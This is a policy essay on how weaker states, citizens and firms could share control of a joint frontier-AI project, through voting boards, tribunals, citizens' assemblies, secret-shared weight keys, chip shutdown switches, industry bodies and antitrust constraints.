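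Two independent boards of experts would advise the politicians. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose and publish part of the results without interference from management. It would also write a plan for changing the laboratory's governance when AI reached certain capabilities. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on expanding programmes and releasing models, help write the safety rules, and audit whether the laboratory followed them.

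This would help members with few specialists of their own the most. It would also barely slow decisions, because the experts couldn't block anything. But that is also the design's main weakness, since a launch the experts warn against still goes ahead if the politicians have the votes. The charter could give the warning more force without giving the experts a veto, for instance by raising the required majority from two thirds to three quarters when they object.

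The strongest members could also weaken the boards through appointments. The politicians would choose the first experts on both boards, and members of the Mission Alignment Board would then propose their own successors, so an early bias could last a long time. To prevent this, the charter could let the smaller members fill a fixed number of places. In the safety audits, the Scaling and Deployment Board would partly be checking its own work, because it would help write the safety rules and share responsibility for applying them.

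Two details of the plan could hurt small members directly. The other states would have to approve each state's representative by supermajority, which would let them reject a persistent critic. The laboratory could also suspend a member's vote or expel it for serious breaches, including "deliberate obstruction" of the mission. Petropoulos and colleagues want to avoid the kind of paralysis that the Russian veto causes at the UN. But a country that votes against three launches because it thinks the models are unsafe could look obstructive to members that want the launches to go ahead.

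The plan is stronger on information. Petropoulos and colleagues call for whistleblower protection, public safety assessments, and disclosure of the capabilities and goals of models, including models still in training. They treat hiding information without a clear security reason as grounds for ending a programme. They also warn that demanding too much detail about small projects slows researchers down while important strategic choices escape scrutiny.

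However, somebody has to decide what counts as a clear security reason. Countries with partial membership would see only less sensitive work, and the plan for changing the laboratory's governance might bring in wider security clearances and more centralisation as models became dangerous. A member could therefore lose access just when it most needed to know what the laboratory was doing. The charter could guarantee every voting member the full test results, perhaps in a secure room, at least 30 days before a launch vote. The vote couldn't take place if any voting member hadn't received them, so anyone who wanted a quick launch would have a reason to share them.

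If reports were quarterly, a laboratory could finish a model and use it for research for nearly three months before the members heard about it. Reports triggered by events, such as a model passing a test for dangerous capabilities, would protect members better.

### Settling disputes

Members will disagree about whether one of them has broken the charter, and MacAskill's draft has no court or arbitrator to decide. A claim that the US had withheld profits would presumably go to a vote in which the US held 52%. Arbitration would help the weaker side most, since the stronger side can usually get what it wants by voting or refusing to act.

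A strong member can still disable a tribunal by refusing to appoint its judges. The US blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, and by December 2019 too few members remained to hear appeals. To prevent this, an AI charter could let an outside official fill any seat left empty for 60 days. It could also let judges stay in office until their replacements are appointed.

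The larger difficulty is speed, because a ruling two years after a launch would do little for a country that thought the launch was dangerous. The tribunal would need the power to freeze a decision while it considered the complaint. But if each of nine members could demand its own 30-day freeze, together they could delay a launch by 270 days. Allowing only one freeze per launch, which the tribunal could extend only if it found the complaint plausible, would limit the delay to a month in most cases. The US might accept a month's delay if the project was well ahead of its rivals, but probably not in a close race.

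### Citizens' assemblies

All of these protections belong to governments, and most governments would have no seat in a small project. The people they govern have little voice elsewhere either. According to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, when the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, nobody from the Global South or civil society spoke except member states' representatives.

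The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a different kind of representation that month: a global citizens' assembly independent of both the AI companies and national governments. They argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that it could help slow the AI race. Its members would be ordinary people chosen by lottery, who would hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations.

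Landemore and Tang compare the race to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Rousseau. The hunters catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Landemore and Tang think companies and governments would likewise prefer a shared slowdown to a temporary lead, but race because they don't trust each other.

A shared slowdown requires more trust in each rival as the number of rivals grows. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 3 to each party, racing is worth 1 whatever the others do, and slowing down while another party races is worth 0. With one rival, a party should slow down if it thinks the chance that the rival will do the same is more than one in three. With five rivals that decide independently, it has to be just over 80% confident in each of them.

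Landemore and Tang argue that such trust requires verification and a witness whom every party believes. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. But evaluators who work for the companies, and judge them by the companies' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival government.

The argument depends on the leader preferring mutual cooperation (the stag) to racing. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a leader with a good enough chance of winning would race even if it trusted everybody. An assembly also couldn't detect a secret training run, so it would depend on inspectors for evidence. It might be well placed to judge that evidence in public, though, because its members wouldn't owe their seats to any government or company.

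The 2021 Global Assembly on climate is one precedent at a global scale. Its organisers chose 100 people through a lottery that used NASA data on population density, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). If a similar lottery for AI followed population exactly, about 91 of the 100 members would come from countries outside MacAskill's founding group, so the assembly would fill the gap that Landemore and Tang are worried about. But it would do little for small states as such. A country of one million people would have roughly a 1% chance of having a member, while India would have about 17.

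John Dryzek and colleagues argued in 2011 that states might accept such an assembly more easily than an elected world parliament. One reason, according to *The Global Climate Assembly*, is that the US may see the assembly as less of a challenge to Congress.

Getting powerful institutions to listen is harder. The 2021 assembly presented its conclusions at the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow. *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues) examines what followed and focuses on how hard it is to link an assembly to the institutions that govern the climate. DemocracyNext, which itself promotes citizens' assemblies, points out more bluntly that the assembly's declaration consisted of seven broad, one-sentence statements, which global institutions can't enforce anyway.

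An assembly could produce something more specific if it chose among finished texts. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* suggests this for a single country. A council that included 100 representative citizens would spend three months learning about AI, then select three AI constitutions from a pool of candidates written by others. Developers could use the selected constitutions, but whoever chose the candidates would have much of the power.

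Landemore's own plan aims for both speed and depth. In her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposes starting with a worldwide consultation through AI chatbots, which could produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People from different countries would then discuss and correct the draft online. Finally, national assemblies and, where possible, referendums would feed into a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the text.

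The first stage is technically plausible. Landemore notes that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries within a week. But she admits that people who use chatbots may not represent humanity, that AI models have their own cultural biases, and that a few companies would control the process. This last problem is serious because the companies would summarise the public's views on how much to restrict them. Publishing the answers, with names removed, would at least let outsiders check the summaries.

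Critics also doubt that an assembly is democratic. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's book on replacing elected politicians, accuses her of trying to save democracy by "wringing the democracy out of it". People who aren't picked in the lottery can't vote out those who are. This objection matters less for an assembly that only advises a joint body, since it would take no power from elected governments. An assembly that could stop a launch would need a better answer.

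Landemore asks for less power than that here. She compares the resulting constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners still cite. She concedes that many signatories violate the declaration daily. Its influence also grew over decades, and a project that expected to train AGI within a few years could ignore a similar text. A charter could give the assembly more influence without a veto by requiring the governors to publicly explain their response to its recommendations before they voted on a launch. This would also give any member that wanted to oppose the launch a reason to point to.

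## Keeping the strongest member to the agreement

Voting rules and charter rights protect weaker members only while the strongest member prefers keeping the agreement to breaking it, which can change after everyone has signed. The political scientist James Fearon explained this commitment problem in 1995, in a study of why states go to war. War is costly, so there is usually a bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting. But a state that expects to become stronger can't credibly promise to honour today's bargain later, and the other state may attack while it still has a chance. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that this happens when power shifts quickly and by a large amount, because nothing the rising state can hand over now makes up for what it could take later. Bargaining can collapse in this way even when both sides have complete information, as Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating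 Restraint*, so honest talks alone don't solve the problem.

### A promise that stops paying

In the original bargaining example, country A gets 53.3 of the 100 points that a joint project is worth, and B and C get 23.3 each. Suppose a breakthrough then gives A a chance to seize control of the project. Success would be worth 80 to A, and failure would be worth nothing. If its chance of success is p, A keeps the bargain only if

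80 × p < 53.3

so p has to be below about two thirds.

A can also profit from the breakthrough without seizing anything, by using the threat of seizure to renegotiate. If p is 90%, an attempt at seizure is worth 72 points to A. Suppose B and C closed their own AI programmes when they joined, so a seizure would leave them with nothing. If the three renegotiate with equal bargaining weights, they divide the other 28 points equally. A gets 81.3, and B and C get 9.3 each, less than the 10 each could have had by staying out. A would promise not to use the breakthrough, but B has no reason to believe that promise. If B is sure that A will renegotiate, it won't sign, and A loses too, because it gets only the 40 points it can get alone.

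B is rarely that sure, which makes it less likely to refuse. With these numbers, it should refuse only if it thinks the breakthrough is more than 95% likely. If an attempted seizure would also do B and C 20 points of damage each, that threshold drops to about 65%. Patell and Guest likewise argue that other states are easier to reassure when they doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the US will gain one, or that the US would use it against them. They write about rivals that might attack the US out of fear for their survival. Applying their reasoning to partners in a joint project is an inference, and allies presumably have less to fear.

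The safeguards that founders might write into a charter affect different parts of A's calculation:

| Change to the example | A keeps the bargain if its chance of success is below |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| A's agreed share rises to 60 | 75% |
| Control is worth only 60 | 89% |
| A loses 20 if it tries and fails | 73% |
| A loses 20 if it tries, even if it succeeds | 92% |
| Control is worth 160 | 33% |

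A penalty deters A much more effectively if it still applies after A wins. But a penalty that looks large at signing can become trivial if the prize grows, which Patell and Guest call the "power shift" problem. In their "type shift" problem, a government's aims change because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. For example, one president might value sole control at 80 and the next at 160.

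Patell and Guest doubt that public promises would be enough on their own. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to foreigners if the US gained from it, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. Spending money up front to show good faith doesn't help much either, since a government that planned to break its word would have even more reason to pay. The risk of catastrophe may not restrain the leading country either, because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, the benefits of stronger AI go mainly to whoever develops it, while everybody shares the risk.

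### Interim terms and renegotiation

Founders can make the first terms temporary and require everyone to renegotiate later. Intelsat's members did this, and the US ended up with fewer votes. According to Forethought, the US accepted the commitment to renegotiate in exchange for a quick agreement on good terms, and expected the later terms to be worse for it. The interim agreement required the US to convene the conference to negotiate the new terms. It also set some principles for them, including that every party could contribute to policy. Even so, the new agreement didn't take effect until four years after the talks began in February 1969.

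Renegotiation helps weaker members only if the leader's advantage has shrunk by then. The table applies the Nash solution to the original example, with different outside options at the deadline:

| At the deadline | A's outside option | B's and C's, each | A gets | B and C get, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 40 | 10 | 53.3 | 23.3 |
| A's lead has shrunk | 25 | 15 | 40 | 30 |
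| A's lead has grown | 72 | 5 | 78 | 11 |

If A's lead grows, B and C would have done better to make the first terms permanent, assuming A then kept them.

An AI lead may well shrink, because rivals can copy published methods and hire away staff. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models only about seven months ahead of China's. A joint project could also narrow the gap between its own members, because the other founders would host data centres and train engineers. But a small American lead over China is weak evidence about the lead over Canada or the Netherlands, which have far less computing power. A small lead could also grow much larger if AI does more and more of the work of AI research, as it might. Nobody knows which effect will be stronger, so interim terms are risky for the weaker founders.

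MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought increases the risk for founders other than the US, because its interim terms could last until five years after AGI. If AGI brings a sudden shift in power, those founders would renegotiate just after losing most of their leverage. The US could also delay renegotiation by arguing that AGI hadn't arrived yet. The draft lets an expert committee settle that question, but it doesn't specify who appoints the experts.

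Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, write that a leading state would prefer to keep its technological advantage and promise not to threaten anybody with it. They expect lagging states to see the danger that, by the time the leader develops weapons nobody foresaw at signing, those states might be too far behind to object. Lagging states may therefore push early, while they still have military and economic leverage, for an agreement that preserves the balance of power.

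The weaker founders could reduce the gamble by fixing some terms now and leaving others open. Protections such as the ban on AI loyal to one country should be permanent, because they will matter most if the US pulls ahead. Vote shares could be temporary, with a review before the first training run above a set size instead of after AGI. The charter could also lower the US share to 40% on a fixed date unless two thirds of the founders voted to keep it higher. The US, rather than the weaker founders, would then need a new agreement. However, this would only change what legally applies if the founders fail to agree, and a country that could seize the project might ignore the charter.

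### The right to leave

A right to leave most benefits the member with the best alternative to membership. In the example, A could get 40 points or more by leaving, while B would get 10 at most, and less if it had closed its own programme. Yet a government may refuse to join a body it can't leave, and Finke argues that a member with no lawful way out is more likely to cheat.

MacAskill's draft has no clause on withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member generally can't withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. The draft provides no court to enforce this rule, so it may offer little protection against an American exit. The other founders would probably be safer if the treaty included an explicit right to leave and listed what a departing member would lose, such as its equity, its access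 to the models and any project equipment on foreign soil.

An extra difficulty with an agreement to limit AI is that members may have a good reason to end it, once development has become safe enough. Finke's July 2026 paper examines how they should decide this. It assumes a cap on the computing power used to train a model, which the members could raise in steps. In its scenario, the NATO countries and China have signed, but some states outside the agreement could still develop fairly advanced AI. Members can't switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. They take the danger about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s, but they expect large economic gains from AI.

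Finke judges possible conditions for raising the cap by four criteria. In order of importance, a condition should be accurate, meaning that it is met only when the risks have fallen; leave members enough sovereignty; be easy to verify; and have a good precedent in earlier treaties.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
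| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members choose the condition later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These are one author's judgements, but they show why the choice is hard. The most accurate condition has little precedent and is harder to verify than a date. Companies would also work hard to pass whatever test the members chose. Finke describes an AI system that people tried to break for about 3,000 hours without getting it to produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days, so a treaty that relied on the first test would have raised the cap too early.

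Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on these conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also leave on four months' notice if it cited extraordinary events.

Leaving the conditions until later is sensible, because research during the five years could show what safety requires. But the rule for what happens if members can't agree on them seems to favour whichever member most wants to race. If an extension needs unanimous consent, that member can end the cap by refusing both the conditions and the extension. Finke suggests letting a subset of members decide, which would remove this veto but might put off the US or China. Keeping the cap until members agreed to raise it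 would protect the cautious ones, but any one of them could then keep it in place for decades.

Finke designed the notice period for a case where a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips to catch up and is starting to build. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, so members with four months' notice could leave in time to stay ahead. But if the US itself wanted to leave, the other members would have four months to prepare for a race against a country that was already seven months ahead. Finke wouldn't include a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

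The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. It has no end date and requires a year's notice to withdraw. During that year, a departing member would have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still face sanctions or military action if it pursued superintelligence. These terms could deter a middle-sized country, but only China could plausibly enforce them against the US, and only the US against China, and either would have to risk a war.

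The history of arms control suggests that strong states do leave agreements. The US and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, when neither wanted the other to gain an advantage. In 2002, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the US withdrew, citing the changed situation and new missile threats. This fits Fearon's account well, though the US withdrew openly, as the treaty allowed. North Korea, a far weaker state, left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and accepted the sanctions that followed.

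Reputation may be too weak to hold an AI agreement together, which is a problem for Finke's scenario. Finke notes that a good reputation is most valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with those without it. Patell and Guest think a country with a decisive advantage might no longer need those trading partners, although they expect it to care somewhat about being admired rather than feared.

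### Data centres abroad

MacAskill's plan relies on physical control, which doesn't depend on the leading member's reputation. It would put half of the computing capacity outside the US, give every founder a shutdown switch, and split control of the encrypted weights.

Patell and Guest discuss a similar use of chips as a deposit. The US would keep chips in a place it didn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the US broke its commitments. This is the kind of penalty that A would pay even after winning. They see three difficulties with such deposits:

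- If the US gets its deposit back on a known date, it can wait until then and break its word the next day. Chips avoid this because the US could leave them abroad indefinitely while still using them.
- A deposit large enough to deter a country with powerful AI may be too large for any government to accept today. MacAskill's plan partly avoids this as well, because half of the capacity is a share that grows with the project.
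- The US might take the chips back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack, so the US would have to surprise both its victim and the host.

However, half of the chips may provide much more than half of the value of controlling them all, because a country that seized the American sites could train more slowly or add chips from private data centres at home. If having only half of the chips reduced the value of control from 80 to 60, A would still break the bargain if it had a 90% chance of success. The hosts must also be willing to destroy American-funded chips. Germany and Japan might hesitate, because they have American military bases and rely on the US for their defence.

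### Splitting the key to the weights

The members can encrypt the weights and divide the key among themselves through threshold secret sharing, a method that Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979. It lets any group of at least a chosen size rebuild the key, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

Shamir's version uses geometry. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The organiser picks a random line that starts at a height of 7, say one that rises by 3 with each step. The heights after one, two and three steps are 10, 13 and 16, and each person gets one of them. Any two people can draw the line and trace it back to 7. One person alone can't, because a line from any starting height could pass through that person's point. Real systems use a form of arithmetic that makes this exactly true. To require six people out of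 nine, the organiser uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

In MacAskill's plan, two thirds of the founding members (six of nine) could unlock the weights, but no proposal can pass a vote without US support. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 don't include the US, and any of those 28 groups could unlock a model that the US had voted to keep locked. They could then run it in a data centre outside the US.

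The US would almost certainly object. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto in any such system, because the others could otherwise combine against them. The project could give the US a veto by requiring two keys to unlock. The US would hold one key, and any five of the other eight founders could together rebuild the second. Unlocking would then take the US and five other founders, as a major decision does under the founder condition in MacAskill's summary.

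The weaker founders should think carefully before agreeing to two keys, because an American exit would leave them with files they couldn't open. Under the six-of-nine rule, they could still use the models they had helped pay for if the US left, which would improve their outside option and therefore their position in every later negotiation. A compromise would be to use two keys but store a copy of the American one with a neutral country, which would release it only if the US withdrew or took over a site.

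Secret sharing is old and reliable, but it protects only an encrypted copy of the weights. To run a model, a data centre has to decrypt the weights and load them into its chips, where whoever controls the machines may be able to copy them. The company that trains the model has the weights before anyone encrypts them, and probably has earlier versions saved from training. Cryptographers know how to compute with split data without reassembling it, but this is far too slow for frontier models.

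Special chips could help by decrypting the weights only inside a sealed, tamper-resistant unit. Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief might need to break into just one such device to extract a powerful model. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take several years to develop. Locking up the weights again would also leave the host with anything the model had already produced, such as a design for a new weapon or a better training method.

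### Who can switch it off

A shutdown switch can stop a running model, but if it depends on a signal from Tokyo, the host can easily defeat it by cutting the cable. Chips that need regular permission to keep running are harder to bypass. Aarne and Petrie describe devices that accept only instructions signed by the agreed governments and lock themselves when those instructions expire, for example after three months. If the US seized a site, the other governments could refuse to sign new instructions. The US would still have up to three months to use the model, which might be enough time to copy it or get around the lock. Weekly permission would reduce this to seven days, but a dispute or technical fault would then stop the project much sooner.

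The other founders would also have to trust the chips, which American companies would probably design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each device contain two security processors, made by countries that don't trust each other, and lock if the processors disagree. Inspectors could also take random chips apart. If 1,000 chips had a hidden weakness and inspectors examined one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of the weak chips. But they could miss a flaw in the shared design, because every chip would match the approved plans.

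These safeguards don't have to be perfect. If they reduced A's chance of a successful seizure from 90% to 60%, an attempt would be worth 48 to A, so A would keep its 53.3 instead. If control were worth 160, the safeguards would have to reduce the chance to one in three.

A founder could also misuse its switch. If every founder had access, one government could threaten to stop the project unless it got more contracts or a larger share of the profits. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a country secretly frees its own chips from the controls and then refuses to renew everyone else's. Some people, they point out, might welcome this leverage if it helped weaker states demand more safety or a fairer division of benefits, but a government could also use it for bad reasons.

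Requiring several founders to act together would make misuse less likely. Suppose each of the eight founders other than the US has a 3% chance each year of wanting a needless shutdown, and a 60% chance of acting in time in a real emergency. If they decide independently, the results are:

| Founders needed to shut down | Needless shutdown in a given year | Shutdown works in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
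| One | 22% | 99.9% |
| Two | 2% | 99% |
| Three | 0.1% | 95% |
| Four | Below 0.01% | 83% |

Two or three founders seem better than one. The 3% and 60% are only illustrative, though, and governments don't decide independently. The same American pressure could keep all eight from acting, which is a reason to choose two instead of three. A single founder could still have the right to pause the project for 48 hours, perhaps once a year, to give the others time to look at its evidence.

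The US might reject even this. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches and shared chip licences as options for their treaty, but their draft includes only milder deterrents. Patell and Guest think the US is very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty today, and they aren't sure that it should. The US could change its mind if it came to fear a preventive attack more than foreign control over its data centres. The other founders would need to have a tested design ready by then, because the hardware would take years to build and the US government's fear might not last that long.

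## Bodies made up of firms

MacAskill's plan offers companies equity but no votes. Yet companies build the frontier models, and several have started to form their own bodies. Unlike a government, which keeps its citizens if it slows down, a company that slows down can lose its customers to a rival within weeks. It can usually leave an industry body without handing over its chips or facing sanctions. Its directors answer to shareholders, many of whom invested because they expected growth. Competition law also limits what companies may agree on. Executives could go to prison for agreeing to cut production, as oil-exporting states openly do.

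When firms can easily leave, the least willing one can decide what the others do. Suppose four laboratories discuss a pause. A would pause even if two rivals carried on, B even if one did, and C only if none did. D won't pause, so C drops out. That leaves B with two active rivals, so B drops out too. A then has three active rivals and also drops out. If a law forced D to pause, all four would pause.

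### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the main standing body of frontier developers. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three conditions for joining. A company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks, publish guidelines for managing them, and have a safety process that may delay or suspend a launch. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its work for at least three years. These conditions are fairly loose, since a company that has never delayed a launch can qualify if its process allows a delay. For membership purposes, the Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at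 least 12 months, so a company almost a year behind the leaders could join.

Members' fees fund the Forum, which had revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year. If the six members paid equally and were the only source of revenue, each would have paid $500,000. An executive director runs the Forum, and its board oversees it. At least four of the six board members work in policy or public affairs. Those roles suit a body that writes guidance, but the people in them probably can't stop a training run.

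The Frontier Model Forum works mainly on biological and cyber risks, model security, and companies' own safety frameworks, and it later added nuclear risks. Its members can agree fairly easily on these subjects, because none of them wants its model to help someone make a bioweapon. None of its workstreams covers job losses or the concentration of power, where the members' interests may conflict with the public's.

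Neither the annual report nor the governance page gives the board's voting rule, the fee schedule or the procedure for choosing workstreams, so an outsider can't tell whether one large member could block a project. When the founders launched the Forum, they promised an advisory board of people with diverse backgrounds to help guide its priorities. The current governance page mentions only the executive director and the board of members' representatives. The Forum has taken over a $12 million research fund from the Meridian Institute, an outside organisation that managed the fund until it announced its own closure in 2025.

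The Forum's most substantial agreement, reached in March 2025, is that members will share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. It doesn't cover training schedules or release dates, which rivals can't safely discuss under American law.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in frontier AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the general direction, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Nine days after the essay, ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. The suit may well fail, because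 public support for an idea isn't necessarily an agreement to act on it, but it shows that a joint pause could quickly end up in court.

The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts generally treat a bare agreement between rivals to limit output as illegal, whatever its benefits. Those harmed can sue for three times their losses. A safety motive may not protect such an agreement. An engineers' society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected its argument that competition itself was too dangerous.

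AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials have mostly been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The Justice Department's antitrust chief invited the companies to bring him specific concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests the government's 2014 guidance on sharing cyber threats as a model for safety cooperation. The guidance covers the kind of technical information in the Forum's agreement, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

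Critics suspect the companies want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would crush new companies that can't afford to comply. This objection is less convincing against a plan in which only the leading companies pause, because smaller rivals would catch up, which is the opposite of what a cartel wants. But if every developer had to pay for the same audits, the cost would hurt small companies most. The rules could avoid much of this by applying only above a high level of capability.

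A company can legally pause on its own, as Anthropic did when it delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. Companies can also jointly lobby for a law that binds all of them, because courts protect the right to petition the government even when rivals do it together. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and argued that only law could make them all comply. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI could surpass humans, with laboratories proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Ya Libnan noted that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after the first essay.

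OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) and Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) report that they are modelling it on a regulator for American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

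FINRA, which regulates American brokers, reserves board seats for small firms. It has power because almost every broker that deals with the public must belong to it, a government agency oversees it, and it can ban people from the industry. The new authority for AI laboratories would lack these sources of power, so a laboratory that disliked a ruling could leave.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, and they would have a reason to remain members because leaving would end this protection. Ball also suggests that these bodies could pass safety information between rivals, which carries less antitrust risk than sharing it directly. Companies could pick the most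 lenient of the competing certifiers, so the plan would depend on the government supervising the certifiers well.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Published accounts don't identify who drafted the one-page document. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House lunch. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon is a signatory, although both are among the Forum's six members. Nvidia signed but isn't on the Forum's board. No Chinese laboratory or foreign government signed.

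Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An outside auditor checks the company.
- An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the audit reports. They go to the board of the company that paid for them, so a rival that might slow down if it trusted the others learns nothing from them. Other law might still give the promises some force. If a company claimed to have an independent audit and didn't, the FTC could perhaps treat the claim as deceptive.

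On 3 December, the companies set deadlines for the accord, agreeing to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that in September the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. A separate government report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days of early October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

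### Voting in technical standards bodies

Companies have made joint decisions in technical standards bodies for decades. Two of the best known weigh their members' votes differently. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, tries for consensus first. If that fails, a proposal generally needs 71% of the weighted votes cast, and a company's weight rises with its turnover in electronic communications. At W3C, which writes standards for the web, each member organisation has one vote, and related companies share one. Its groups also look for consensus and vote only as a last resort. If a member formally objects, the decision goes to a council made up mainly of people elected by the members.

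Suppose three large companies have 20 votes each under ETSI's system and 40 small ones have one each. Any two of the large companies can block a proposal, because together they hold 40% of the votes. If every company had one vote, the 40 small ones would hold 93% of the votes and could pass anything by themselves.

There is some evidence that large firms have too much influence at ETSI. In 2022, the European Commission complained that some multinationals had acquired more votes than bodies representing whole groups of stakeholders. The EU then changed the law so that only national standards organisations decide on standards that the Commission has requested. Aija Leiponen found in 2008 that companies active in outside industry consortia contributed more to new mobile phone standards, so companies can also gain influence before anybody votes.

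Equal votes haven't made members equally powerful at W3C either. In 2004, Apple, Mozilla and Opera started their own group after W3C rejected their plans for HTML, the language of web pages. They could put their own version into their browsers whatever W3C decided, and in 2019 W3C agreed to let the rival group take the lead on HTML. Large firms do sometimes lose, as in 2022, when W3C approved a standard for digital identifiers over formal objections from Google, Apple and Mozilla. That standard didn't depend on browser makers adopting it, which may explain why their objections mattered less.

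AI companies are therefore likely to have the most influence over rules that only they can carry out. They also have less reason to compromise than members of standards bodies do. A phone maker that ignores the common standard makes phones that can't connect to the network, but an AI company that ignores an agreed pause may gain customers. ETSI and W3C are good models for agreeing on incident reports or safety tests, but much weaker ones for deciding how fast to develop AI.

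### Influence through shares

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an open global investment model, which would spread influence without a new international body. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. Even rival powers could invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. Each company would follow the law of its host state, probably the US, and that state could block dangerous products or halt development.

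Bostrom's main argument is that countries already have laws that protect shareholders, while an AGI treaty would take years to negotiate and would rely on untested rules. Foreign investors would have a reason to defend the company's independence, and rivals might feel slightly less need to race. He doesn't expect investment alone to make China give up its own projects.

Influence would depend heavily on the type of share. Bostrom gives an illustration with three classes, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Suppose the company issues them in the following proportions:

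| Class | Share of profits | Votes per share | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, open to everybody | 90% | 1 | 7.6% |
| B, for citizens of countries that accept AI safety rules | 9% | 10 | 7.6% |
| C, for founders | 1% | 1,000 | 84.7% |

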